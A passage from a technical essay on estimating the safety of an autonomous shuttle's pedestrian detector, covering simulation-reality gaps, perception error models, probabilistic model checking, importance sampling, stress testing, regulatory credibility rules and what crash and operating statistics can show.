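This bound is almost useless for a safe vehicle. If the computed risk is 10^-6 and D is 0.01, the true risk could be anything from zero to just over 0.01, which is ten thousand times the computed value. And a distance of 0.01 would already be quite good. Even if chance were the only source of error, 500 hours of recordings would typically leave a distance of about 0.003 for the scenarios in the shuttle's table. To reduce it to 10^-6, the fleet would have to record for about 95,000 years.

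The bound is so weak because it allows for the possibility that all the excess falls on scenarios in which the shuttle is certain to fail. A more useful bound compares ratios. Suppose no modelled scenario is more than c times as frequent in the world as in the model, and the scenarios missing from the model have a total probability of e. Each modelled scenario then contributes at most c · m(s) · q(s) to the true risk. The missing ones contribute at most e, even if the shuttle fails in all of them. Therefore:

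R_w ≤ c · R_m + e

With c = 3 and nothing missing, a computed risk of 10^-6 guarantees a true risk of at most 3 × 10^-6.

The engineers can keep c low by deliberately overstating how often dangerous scenarios occur in the model. They can raise the yearly figures for people who step out close to a shuttle to their upper limits, from 400 to 930 without an umbrella and from 20 to 240 with one. Taking the extra 750 encounters from the 480,000 ordinary crossings reduces the share of ordinary crossings by less than 0.2%. If they do this for every dangerous scenario, c stays close to 1. This is a workable way to be conservative about frequencies because the model still describes a street that could exist.

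Missing scenarios are harder to deal with. With e = 0.0004 from the Good-Turing estimate, the bound is about 400 times the computed risk, however good the rest of the model is. This bound assumes that the shuttle fails every time it meets something new, which is too pessimistic. The engineers could reconstruct the 40 encounters whose types occurred only once and run the shuttle through them. These can represent encounters of unseen types, by the argument behind the Good-Turing estimate, provided nobody used them for training. If the shuttle handles all 40, its failure rate in such encounters is below about 7% at 95% confidence. The bound then falls to about 3 × 10^-5, which is still thirty times the computed risk.

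### The same test in simulation and in reality

Both bounds assume that the shuttle fails as often in a simulated scenario as in the real one. To check this, engineers have to run the same test in simulation and in the real world.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares simulation with reality using a small model car on indoor tracks. The researchers ran each test in reality and in simulation, and also tried two mixtures. In "vehicle-in-the-loop" tests, the real car moves but receives simulated sensor data, while in "mixed reality" tests it receives real sensor data with virtual objects drawn in. They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands, and the other used lidar to find obstacles and then planned a path around them. The table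 gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or a departure from the track.

| Test | Driving system | Reality | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straights | Camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on straights | Lidar | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
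| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Lidar | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Lidar | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

The simulation showed camera-system failures at the bend that didn't happen in reality, and it showed none of the failures that system had in the unfamiliar room. To find out why the lidar system failed at the bend, the team gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so the failures came from perception. The simulated car's physics were also inaccurate (its left turns were 45% too tight), but that didn't cause these failures.

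The counts are so small that, even if the lidar system's true failure rates were equal, a gap as wide as four in eight against none in eight would arise about 8% of the time. A toy car in a laboratory also differs greatly from a shuttle in traffic. Still, the mixed-reality result is encouraging because the town could use the same method. The shuttle would drive along a closed street while software adds women with umbrellas to its camera images, so nobody would be at risk.

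*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), maps 235 studies of gaps between simulation and reality. Fifty address the realism of surrounding traffic, but only 12 address that of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, who matter most for the shuttle. Only 61 report more than one category of measures, such as both sensor data and driving behaviour. According to the survey, making a simulation more realistic in one respect doesn't establish that its test verdicts agree with those from real-world tests.

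This caution applies to most realism scores. Some compare images pixel by pixel. Others compare paths, as the model-car experiment did with the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back. A well-known score for simulated traffic comes from Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023. Entrants produce 32 eight-second continuations of each recorded scene, and the score measures how probable the recorded movements are given those continuations. The score combines features such as speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road.

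An environment model can score well on average and still leave out the behaviour that matters. In the shuttle's recordings, people stepped out from behind a vehicle in only 50 of 6,350 encounters. A model whose pedestrians never did this would be realistic in more than 99% of encounters but useless for testing the brakes.

The engineers could instead stage 200 scenes with dummies on a closed street, rebuild each one in simulation, and compare the detector's misses. Suppose it misses the dummy in 20 real scenes and 20 simulated ones, but only eight scenes are in both groups. The miss rates are equal, which may be enough for estimating risk. But an engineer who uses the simulation to find failures would spend more than half the time on failures that don't occur in reality.

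The bound can include this error. If the shuttle's real failure rate in modelled scenarios exceeds the simulated one by d, averaged over the encounters in the town, then:

R_w ≤ c · R_m + d + e

Staging 200 scenes with no unpredicted failures would only show that d is below about 1.5% for scenes of that kind. People who step out less than 8 metres ahead account for about 0.08% of encounters, so an error of 1.5% there adds only about 1.2 × 10^-5 to the risk. It therefore makes sense to stage these rare, dangerous scenes. Ordinary crossings are so common that the engineers would need far more evidence about them, but they can get it from everyday driving.

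### Rules for simulation evidence

European law requires manufacturers to provide much of this evidence but doesn't specify how good it has to be. Under the EU's 2022 approval rules, available on EUR-Lex, a manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that the simulation is credible. An assessor considers its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. The result defines the "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulation as evidence.

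The manufacturer must:

- choose validation scenarios that cover as much of the relevant ODD as possible;
- identify the parameters that most affect the results;
- carry the uncertainty in the inputs and the model through to the output, and add safety margins where necessary;
- justify the difference it tolerates between simulated and real results.

All of this goes into a "simulation handbook". The approval authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests. The rules set no numerical limit on the difference between simulation and reality, so the shuttle's manufacturer could propose 5% or 20% and argue for it. A single limit for all tests would make little sense, since an error that is harmless in a test of comfort could be fatal in a test of braking. But without one, the authority needs people who can judge the manufacturer's argument. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing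 Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking but did not change the credibility rules.

The UN has taken a similar approach. Its existing regulation on driver assistance, also on EUR-Lex, has an annex on the credibility of virtual tools. UN News reports that the rules approved in June 2026 require virtual test environments to meet "strict credibility criteria". A late amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For the shuttle, one limitation might be that the tools have not been validated for umbrellas.

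### Changes after release

A model that matched the town in spring may not match it in autumn if, for example, a new school brings children to the crossing, rental e-scooters appear, or the council moves the parking bays. The shuttle can also change how pedestrians behave. The engineers recorded their 500 hours with a human driver. If pedestrians learn that the driverless shuttle always stops, they may step out in front of it more often, and the frequencies would be out of date soon after the service opened.

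Each change affects a different part of the bound. If more people step out, c rises, and the engineers can recalculate the risk with the new frequencies without repeating any simulations. E-scooters add to e until the model includes them. A scratched camera lens makes real images worse than simulated ones, so it adds to d.

Engineers can detect a change in frequency with a *cumulative sum*, a method from factory quality control. The model predicts about 7.7 close step-outs a week across the fleet. Each week, the engineers add the number that occurred to a running total and subtract 11.1, a value chosen to detect a doubling. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero, and if it exceeds 10, they investigate. If the rate doesn't change, false alarms occur on average less than once every twenty years or so. If the rate doubles, the total grows by about 4 a week, so the alarm comes after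 roughly three weeks.

Changes in the frequency of rarer events take longer to detect. Each year, 20 people holding umbrellas step out close to a shuttle, and a test with the same protection against false alarms would take about eleven months to detect a doubling of that rate.

As with the original recordings, these counts should come from human annotators, who could label a random sample every month. They can also note any types missing from the model, which gives an up-to-date estimate of e.

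ISO 21448 requires monitoring of this kind. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this monitoring includes checking whether the estimate made at release of the remaining risk is still accurate. The new UN rules also require monitoring and reporting after deployment, as GlobalAutoRegs notes.

Under the EU rules, the manufacturer must send the authority a yearly report showing that the vehicle's performance is consistent with the assessment made before release. The report also covers newly identified scenarios relevant to safety. The manufacturer must report a new scenario within a month if it modified the vehicle to deal with a significant, unreasonable risk. If engineers detect within three weeks that close step-outs have doubled, the authority might therefore not find out for almost a year, unless someone has already decided that the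 risk is unreasonable.

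## Calculating system risk from the AI component's errors

To judge the detector by its effect on the whole shuttle, engineers replace it with a statistical description of its mistakes, a *perception error model*. They join this to the environment model and calculate how often the shuttle fails, for example by touching someone. In the earlier sum over scenarios, the term P(failure | s) becomes:

P(failure | s) = Σ P(e | s) · F(s, e), summed over all error sequences e

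An error sequence e records the detector's errors in each frame. F(s, e) is 1 if those errors lead to a failure in scenario s and 0 if they don't. F depends on the tracker, planner and brakes, which engineers can simulate. Only P(e | s), the probability of e given scenario s, depends on the neural network.

Engineers still need labels to estimate P(e | s), but disputes about distant figures stop mattering, because F is the same either way.

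### Ten frames to react

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pedestrian steps out 7.5 metres ahead of the shuttle. The shuttle needs 5 metres to stop and covers the other 2.5 metres in ten frames, so it hits her only if the detector misses her in all ten. The detector misses pedestrians in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.05^10, or about 10^-13.

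Now suppose that 1% of pedestrians are hard to see and the detector misses them in 90% of frames. It misses everyone else in about 4.1% of frames, so the average miss rate is still 5%. The chance of ten misses is now about 0.01 × 0.9^10, or 0.0035. If 100 people a year step out at this distance, the fleet hits one about every three years, compared with one every hundred billion years under the independence assumption.

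The average is also a poor guide to whether a new version of the detector is safer:

| Detector | Average miss rate | Chance of ten misses |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally easy to see | 5% | 10^-13 |
| 1% of people hard to see | 5% | 0.0035 |
| Same, but the miss rate for everyone else falls to 1% | 1.9% | 0.0035 |
| Same as the second row, but the miss rate for hard-to-see people falls to 50% | 4.6% | 0.00001 |

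The third detector has by far the best average but is no safer than the second. The fourth barely improves the average, yet it reduces the risk by a factor of more than 300.

Let h be the detector's miss rate for a particular person. If misses are independent from frame to frame for that person, the chance of missing them in k frames in a row is h^k. Averaged over people, this chance is E[h^k], while the average miss rate is E[h]. An average miss rate of 5% is compatible with a ten-frame risk anywhere from about 10^-13, if h is the same for everyone, to 0.05, if the detector never sees one person in twenty and always sees the rest.

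Misses can also cluster even when the person is no harder to see than usual, for example because a reflection dazzles the camera for half a second. If the detector misses a person in 5% of frames overall, but in 80% of the frames that follow a miss, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.05 × 0.8^9, or about 0.007.

### Model checking with a confusion matrix

Ten frames with two possible outputs each are easy to work out by hand, but a vehicle that steers, brakes and reacts to its own mistakes has far too many possible histories. *Probabilistic model checking* handles them by computer. Engineers describe the system as a Markov chain with a finite number of states, and a program calculates the probability of reaching a bad state, in effect by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that lead there.

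Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied this to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image, much like the network Asaadi and colleagues studied. A controller then uses these estimates to steer left, right or straight on. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

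Nobody can put a camera, the weather and a large network into a Markov chain. The team replaced them all with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the network gives each answer for each true state. They divided position into five classes and heading into three, then counted the network's answers on 11,108 images. For heading, the counts give these probabilities:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
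|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

At each step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the true state, looks up the controller's action and moves the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. With the published probabilities, it has a 26.6% chance of turning right by mistake, mostly because the network mistakes a straight heading for a left one and the controller corrects for it. The aircraft is then right of the centreline and heading right, and the controller has a 3.7% chance of turning it right again, past 35 degrees. Together, these two turns have a probability of about 1% and account for almost all the risk in the first two steps.

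The network's overall accuracy for heading is 70%, but this figure doesn't show which errors are dangerous or how often each occurs. Reading "right" as "left" is dangerous because the controller then steers the wrong way. The opposite mistake would be just as dangerous, but it never occurred in the images.

The program PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to analyse a horizon of 30 steps for a version of the model that also checks the network's outputs. Because the probabilities are only estimates, the team also calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but this was much slower, and they couldn't get beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours. The team also left out transitions that never occurred in the data. The network classified none of the 2,101 images with a left heading as "right", so the analysis treats that mistake as impossible, although its true rate could be as high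 as about 0.14%.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, deal with uncertain probabilities more carefully, in a case close to the shuttle's. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes when its detector finds it. Their method has three steps:

- They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
- For each bin, they calculate a confidence interval for the probability of detection. With n bins, each interval may be wrong with probability at most α/n, so all of them are right with probability at least 1 − α.
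- They widen each interval, because the detector may do better at one end of a bin than at the other. They estimate by how much from a smooth curve fitted to all the data.

The model checker then looks for the worst result that values within the intervals allow. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, if the intervals were widened enough, the true probability of safety lies within the calculated range with the chosen confidence.

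The method was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the widely used detector YOLO11. Detection rates were measured over 500 drives at a constant 6 metres per second, which gave 181,000 data points. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second and had to brake. It crashed in 330 of them. The full method's range for the crash rate contained the observed rate at every bin width tried, while the range from a model that used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals never did.

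That is good evidence for intervals, but they don't solve the ten-frame problem. Suppose the shuttle's 5% miss rate comes from five misses in 100 independent frames. The 95% confidence interval then runs up to 11.3%, and 0.113^10 is about 3 × 10^-10. The risk when 1% of pedestrians are hard to see is still ten million times higher. A wider interval accounts for limited data, but both of these models draw each detection from the current state alone, regardless of earlier misses. If the state contains only a pedestrian's position, the model checker will calculate the chance of ten straight misses as 0.05^10.

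Engineers can fix this by including in the model's state whatever makes misses cluster. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate perception model for each environmental condition. With one matrix for hard-to-see pedestrians and another for everyone else, a model checker would correctly calculate the shuttle's risk as 0.0035. But the engineers must first know which condition to separate out.

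### Choosing a controller for an imperfect detector

Engineers can also use the calculation to change the controller instead of the detector. Approaching the crossing at 3 metres per second makes the trip longer, but lets the shuttle stop in 2.4 metres. If a pedestrian then steps out 7.5 metres ahead, the shuttle has 34 frames in which to detect her and still stop, and the chance of missing her in all of them falls from 0.0035 to about 0.0003.

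*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that automates this kind of choice. Engineers first model the system as if its perception were perfect. DeepDECS then uses confusion matrices to add the perception network's errors to the model, and searches for controllers that meet the requirements. It returns the *Pareto-optimal* ones, meaning that no other controller it found does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

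It can also use quick checks on each network output, such as whether the network's confidence is at least 0.8. Outputs that pass and outputs that fail get separate confusion matrices, so a controller can act more cautiously after an output that fails. In one case study, a simulated robot had to decide at each waypoint whether to wait for another moving object, while keeping its chance of avoiding a collision at 90% or higher. When no collision threatened, the network was right 95% of the time if its output passed the confidence check, but only 50% of the time if the output failed.

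For comparison, Calinescu and colleagues also chose controllers by assuming the network was always right. Only two of the robot's supposedly optimal controllers were predicted to meet the 90% requirement, and the predicted results generally differed from the actual ones. In another case study, which used alerts to keep a driver attentive, none of the controllers chosen this way met the requirements.

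One of their theorems shows that if no controller meets a requirement with perfect perception, none will meet it when a neural network does the perception. The town's engineers could save some work by checking whether such a controller exists before they train a detector.

As with conformal prediction, the guarantees hold only if the test images represent the conditions in which the system operates. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to calculate a new controller after engineers update the network. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), a program searches simulations for cases in which the system breaks its requirements, uses them to fit a simple model of the perception errors, and designs a new controller for that model. The program then repeats these steps with each new controller.

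### Importance sampling

Model checking needs a model with few states. For a detailed simulation, with a real planner and continuous movement, engineers have to run the simulation repeatedly and count failures. If the true probability of failure is P, they need about 100/P runs to estimate it with a typical error of 10% of P. That is about 29,000 runs for a probability of 0.0035, and 100 million for a probability of 10^-6.

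*Importance sampling* reduces this number by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and giving each one less weight in the result. Let p(x) be the probability of a run x in the environment model, and g(x) its probability in the altered simulation. With N runs, the estimate is:

P̂ = (1/N) · Σ F(x_i) · p(x_i) / g(x_i)

F(x) is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered simulation can produce every failure that the environment model can. Suppose the engineers make half the simulated pedestrians hard to see, instead of 1%. Each failure involving a hard-to-see pedestrian then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. The engineers need about 470 runs instead of 29,000 for the same accuracy.

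Being right on average isn't enough, though. The variance of the estimate is:

Var(P̂) = (1/N) · (Σ F(x) · p(x)² / g(x) − P²), summed over all possible runs x

If g(x) is very small for a failure that isn't so rare in reality, p(x)²/g(x) becomes very large. Suppose low sun occurs in 1% of encounters and is as dangerous as being hard to see, but the engineers, who are focusing on umbrellas, include it in only about one run in 100,000. The true risk is about 0.007. About 97% of 10,000-run studies will contain no low-sun failures, and the engineers will then estimate the risk at about 0.0035. In most of the remaining studies, a single low-sun failure with a weight of 1,000 will push the estimate above 0.1.

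The usual study's estimate is therefore wrong by half, and the error bar doesn't show this because the engineers calculate it from the same runs. A simple precaution is to draw a tenth of the runs from the unaltered environment model, so that no run's weight can exceed 10.

The variance also grows sharply when engineers alter too many things at once, because the weights are multiplied together. Suppose a ten-second drive has 200 frames, only ten of which affect the outcome, and the engineers raise the miss rate from 5% to 50% in all 200. The other 190 frames add only noise to the weight and multiply its mean square by about 10^49, so the engineers should alter only the ten that affect the outcome.

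Feng, Sun and colleagues built a method around this idea in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at well-chosen moments and otherwise drive normally. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this because almost every moment of driving is harmless, and the program learns nothing from those moments. They removed the harmless moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with normal traffic.

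In *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng argued that the rarity of critical events remains a central obstacle to training and testing autonomous vehicles. The University of Michigan's test facility, Mcity, has since built accelerated testing into a proposed safety assessment for automated vehicles. The town couldn't assume that the speed-up reported in 2023 would apply to its shuttle, because it came from simulated vehicles. The engineers would need a similar model of pedestrians, and a perception error model that includes pedestrians who are hard to see.

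### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a collision avoidance system for aircraft. A search program controls everything uncertain in a simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements and the sensor's errors. It receives a large penalty if a run ends without a failure, and a smaller penalty for each event, with less likely events penalized more. To get the best score, it has to cause a failure through the most likely sequence of events.

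For the shuttle, the program could choose an ordinary pedestrian and make the detector miss her ten times. The natural logarithm of the probability of this sequence is about −32. If the program chooses a hard-to-see pedestrian instead, the logarithm is −5.7. Because that failure is more probable, the program would learn to choose her. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar test with a simulated car approaching a crossing. A search based on deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more probable than those found by a tree search, and needed fewer simulation runs.

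The search gives an example of a failure but doesn't estimate the failure rate. A thousand different failures, each a tenth as likely as the worst one, would together be a hundred times as likely. Cleaveland and colleagues make a related objection that stress tests of perception find individual inputs that cause trouble but don't cover the range of inputs around them. If the search finds nothing, the shuttle may be safe or the search may be poor. If it finds failures, engineers can use them to decide which events to make more common in importance sampling.

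### Errors that change what the vehicle does

All these calculations require a model of the whole system, but engineers comparing two detectors quickly often want a single score that reflects danger better than the average miss rate does. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) groups objects by their risk of collision and measures the share of each group that the detector finds. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) weights objects by how critical they are to the vehicle.

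*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) also accounts for how long the detector takes to find an object. In its results, a case where the detector found 50% of the objects has a safety score of 0.47, and one where it found only 35% has a score of 0.58. *EPSM* criticizes this metric, arguing that some of the quantities used in the score are correlated and that using RSS to decide which objects matter doesn't work best in critical situations.

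None of these scores requires running the vehicle's planner. Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed one that does in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). They run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and compare where it expects the vehicle to go:

PKL = Σ KL(P(position at t | true objects) ‖ P(position at t | detected objects)), summed over times t

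KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the shuttle's planner would brake with a probability of 0.9 if the detector reported the woman at the crossing, but only 0.1 if the detector missed her. The divergence for that moment is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If she is walking away behind a railing, the planner would act the same way in both cases, so the divergence is zero. Philion and colleagues showed people scenes on which this score and standard scores disagreed, and the people agreed with this score 79% of the time.

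The score measures how much an error changes the plan, not how much harm it does. If the detector falsely detects a pedestrian and the braking probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is also 1.76, although the result is a needless stop instead of a collision. The score also depends on the planner. If the planner ignored pedestrians, every missed pedestrian would score zero, and a detector that missed many of them could still look excellent.

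### Checking the assumptions

Multiplying probabilities assumes that the errors depend only on what the model includes. Engineers can test this assumption by counting how often the detector misses the same person in two consecutive frames. If the shuttle's misses were independent, this would happen in 0.25% of frame pairs. It happens in about 1% of pairs if 1% of pedestrians are hard to see, and in 4% in the dazzled-camera case. The engineers should repeat the count within each group that the model treats as uniform, because the group may contain another hard-to-see subgroup.

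These calculations also assume that the measured errors resemble those in service. The 181,000 data points came from 500 drives towards the same red Toyota, so they aren't independent, and the sample may be smaller than it looks. The vehicle's own behaviour can also change the errors, for example when hard braking tips the camera towards the road. The best check is to let the complete system drive and compare its failures with the prediction, as Cleaveland and colleagues did. They measured the detector at a constant speed and tested the prediction on a braking car. Their check was in a simulator, so the town would have to repeat it with dummies on a closed street. Any error in the environment model would add further error to the prediction.

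These checks can show that a model is too optimistic much more easily than they can show that it is accurate. If the engineers record 1,000 pedestrians for ten frames each and find one whom the detector missed in every frame, they can reject the figure of 10^-13. If they find none, they can only conclude, at 95% confidence, that the probability of missing a pedestrian in all ten frames is below about 0.003. The 10^-13 figure would still depend on the assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame.

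## What operating experience can and cannot show

Engineers can run the complete shuttle and count its failures instead of modelling the detector's errors. The count includes the effects of errors that a model might leave out. A few weeks of service may be enough to measure the rate of frequent events, such as needless hard braking, but measuring the rate of deaths would take longer than any manufacturer could accept.

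### How much driving without a failure is enough

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour of exposure, which here means time in service. The probability of none in t hours is then e^(−λt). If the true rate were λ or higher, a clean record would have at most this probability. Engineers can claim with confidence C that the rate is below λ once the probability has fallen to 1 − C:

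e^(−λt) = 1 − C, so t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

Meyer used a limit of 5 × 10^-8 deaths per hour and a confidence of 90%. Since −ln(0.1) is 2.303, the formula gives 46 million hours of driving without a death, or about 1.842 billion miles at 40 miles per hour. The town's ten shuttles would need about 1,150 years to accumulate those hours.

A fleet whose true rate was half the limit would still have about a two-in-three chance of failing this test by having at least one death in 46 million hours. After one death, the exposure needed for the same claim rises to 3.1 billion miles.

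Meyer cites Kalra and Paddock (2016), who asked how many miles an automated vehicle must drive to demonstrate its reliability. American drivers have roughly one death per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle's rate is no higher takes about 300 million miles without a death. If the vehicle's rate is the same as that of American drivers, estimating it to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, and therefore nearly ten billion miles. Both distances are too long to cover in test driving before release.

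Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found the same obstacle for software in general. They took an observer with no prior belief about a program's failure rate, who has watched it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability of no failure in the next t hours is:

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for a given time without failure, the probability that it will run for the same time again without failure is one half. To have even odds of a billion further hours without failure, an observer must first see a billion hours without failure. Someone who will test for only a thousand hours, but wants even odds of a million more without failure, must have roughly that much confidence in the system before testing begins.

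Fixing faults as they are found makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated mean time to failure grew by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew by a factor of 11.7. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early. Later faults take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less.

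### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers normally have evidence about a program besides its operating time. If they have examined its requirements, design and code, they may be fairly confident that it contains no faults. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, accepted that a claim of no faults could be credible for extremely simple systems, but held that nobody could confirm an extremely low failure rate for complex ones.

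Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, builds an argument on this possibility. Let p be the probability that the program is free of faults, and q the probability that it fails on any one trip if it does have a fault. Then:

P(no failure in n trips) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks as the trips add up, but the first stays the same. If p is 0.9, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing. That isn't quite enough for Rushby, because among ten aircraft types with this level of assurance, one would probably have a fault. He also wants some confidence that a faulty program will survive, which experience can provide.

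The difficulty is that nobody knows q. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Rushby credits to Strigini, Povyakalo, Littlewood and Zhao at City University in London, assumes whatever makes the prediction worst. After r trips without a failure, the probability of m more is:

P = [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(r+m)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^r]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that programmers wrote the shuttle's braking software from a specification, p is 0.9, and the software has run for 10,000 trips without failing. For the next 10,000 trips, the worst value of q is about 1 in 14,000. If q were much larger, the software would probably have failed already, and if it were much smaller, the software would probably get through the next 10,000 trips without failing too.

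| Further trips | Chance of no failure, p = 0.9 and worst q | Chance of no failure, no prior belief |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | At least 97.4% | 50% |
| 90,000 | At least 92.9% | 10% |
| Any number | At least 90% | Approaches zero |

Rushby's rule of thumb is that, with p above 0.9, the trips already completed should exceed a tenth of the total. A claim about a billion hours would then require a hundred million hours of experience, which is still too much to collect before release. But a new aircraft type enters service with only a few planes, so test flights can support a claim about the first six months, and experience from those months can support a claim about the next six.

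The argument is much weaker for the detector. Rushby points out that engineers need requirements and a visible design to justify a high value of p, and machine learning supplies only training data. Even a value of 0.1 would be hard to defend for a detector that overlooks people under umbrellas. With p at 0.1, the argument guarantees at least a 48% chance of another 10,000 trips without a failure, slightly lower than the figure for an observer with no prior belief.

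The inference also assumes that the software stays the same, that future trips resemble past ones, and that someone notices every failure. An update breaks the first assumption. The new program has its own q and no completed trips, and engineers have to justify p again. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can reduce reliability without limit. For a good development record, they calculate that after n successes in n attempts, with no other prior belief, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eleven good releases of the shuttle's software would therefore leave a one in thirteen chance that the twelfth is bad.

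Pan and colleagues propose that engineers document each change and retest the parts it affects. This is reasonable for the braking software, where programmers can often show that an edit leaves most functions unaffected. But retraining the detector may change all of its weights, so engineers have no obvious part to exempt from retesting.

### Which events to count

A fleet's failure rate depends on what its operator counts. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or under manual control,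 and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. That left 736 crashes with usable descriptions.

They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, and answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in this period, and human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Their counts for Waymo give three very different comparisons with human drivers.

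| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The top row is an unfair comparison because it compares every scrape the cars had with only those human crashes that were reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues used the middle row, which is more cautious than the bottom one. In June 2025 the regulator introduced minimum levels of property damage for the crashes companies must report, so the number of reports could fall even if the cars drove as before.

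Injuries are closer to what people care about, but they depend partly on how many people are in the vehicle. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the middle row, 31 were empty.

Disengagements occur more often than injuries, so their rates should be quicker to estimate, but they tend to come in clusters. Pan and colleagues fitted a trend to the monthly disengagements of four companies in California between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month. Assuming independent disengagements, this trend was nearly twice its standard error. After a correction for clustering, it was 1.3 times its standard error, too little to distinguish from no change. The exposure formula also assumes independence, so clustering can make its result too optimistic.

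Near misses are also frequent, but harder to define. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents in a public database by autonomous miles driven in California, and finds 1.67 per million miles. American drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The paper cautions against comparing these figures, because the database includes near misses and software anomalies that no driver would report, and some of the incidents happened outside California.

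Even with a good definition of a near miss, engineers would have to show that the rate of near misses rises and falls with the rate of harm. Versions A and B of the shuttle's software, for example, request remote help about equally often, but the shuttle touches people ten times as often when it runs version A.

### A judge who is nearly always right

Once the town has a criterion, somebody still has to apply it to each event. Suppose the shuttle fails in one encounter in a million. A monitor catches 95% of these failures and raises a false alarm in one harmless encounter in 10,000. In 100 million encounters there would be 100 failures. The monitor would flag 95 of them, along with about 10,000 encounters in which nothing went wrong. The rate it reports is:

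0.95 × 10^-6 + 10^-4 × (1 − 10^-6) ≈ 1.01 × 10^-4

This is about 100 times the true rate. About 99% of the reports are false, even though the monitor is correct in more than 99.98% of encounters.

If engineers know the monitor's error rates, they can correct the result. With s for the share of failures it catches and f for its rate of false alarms:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

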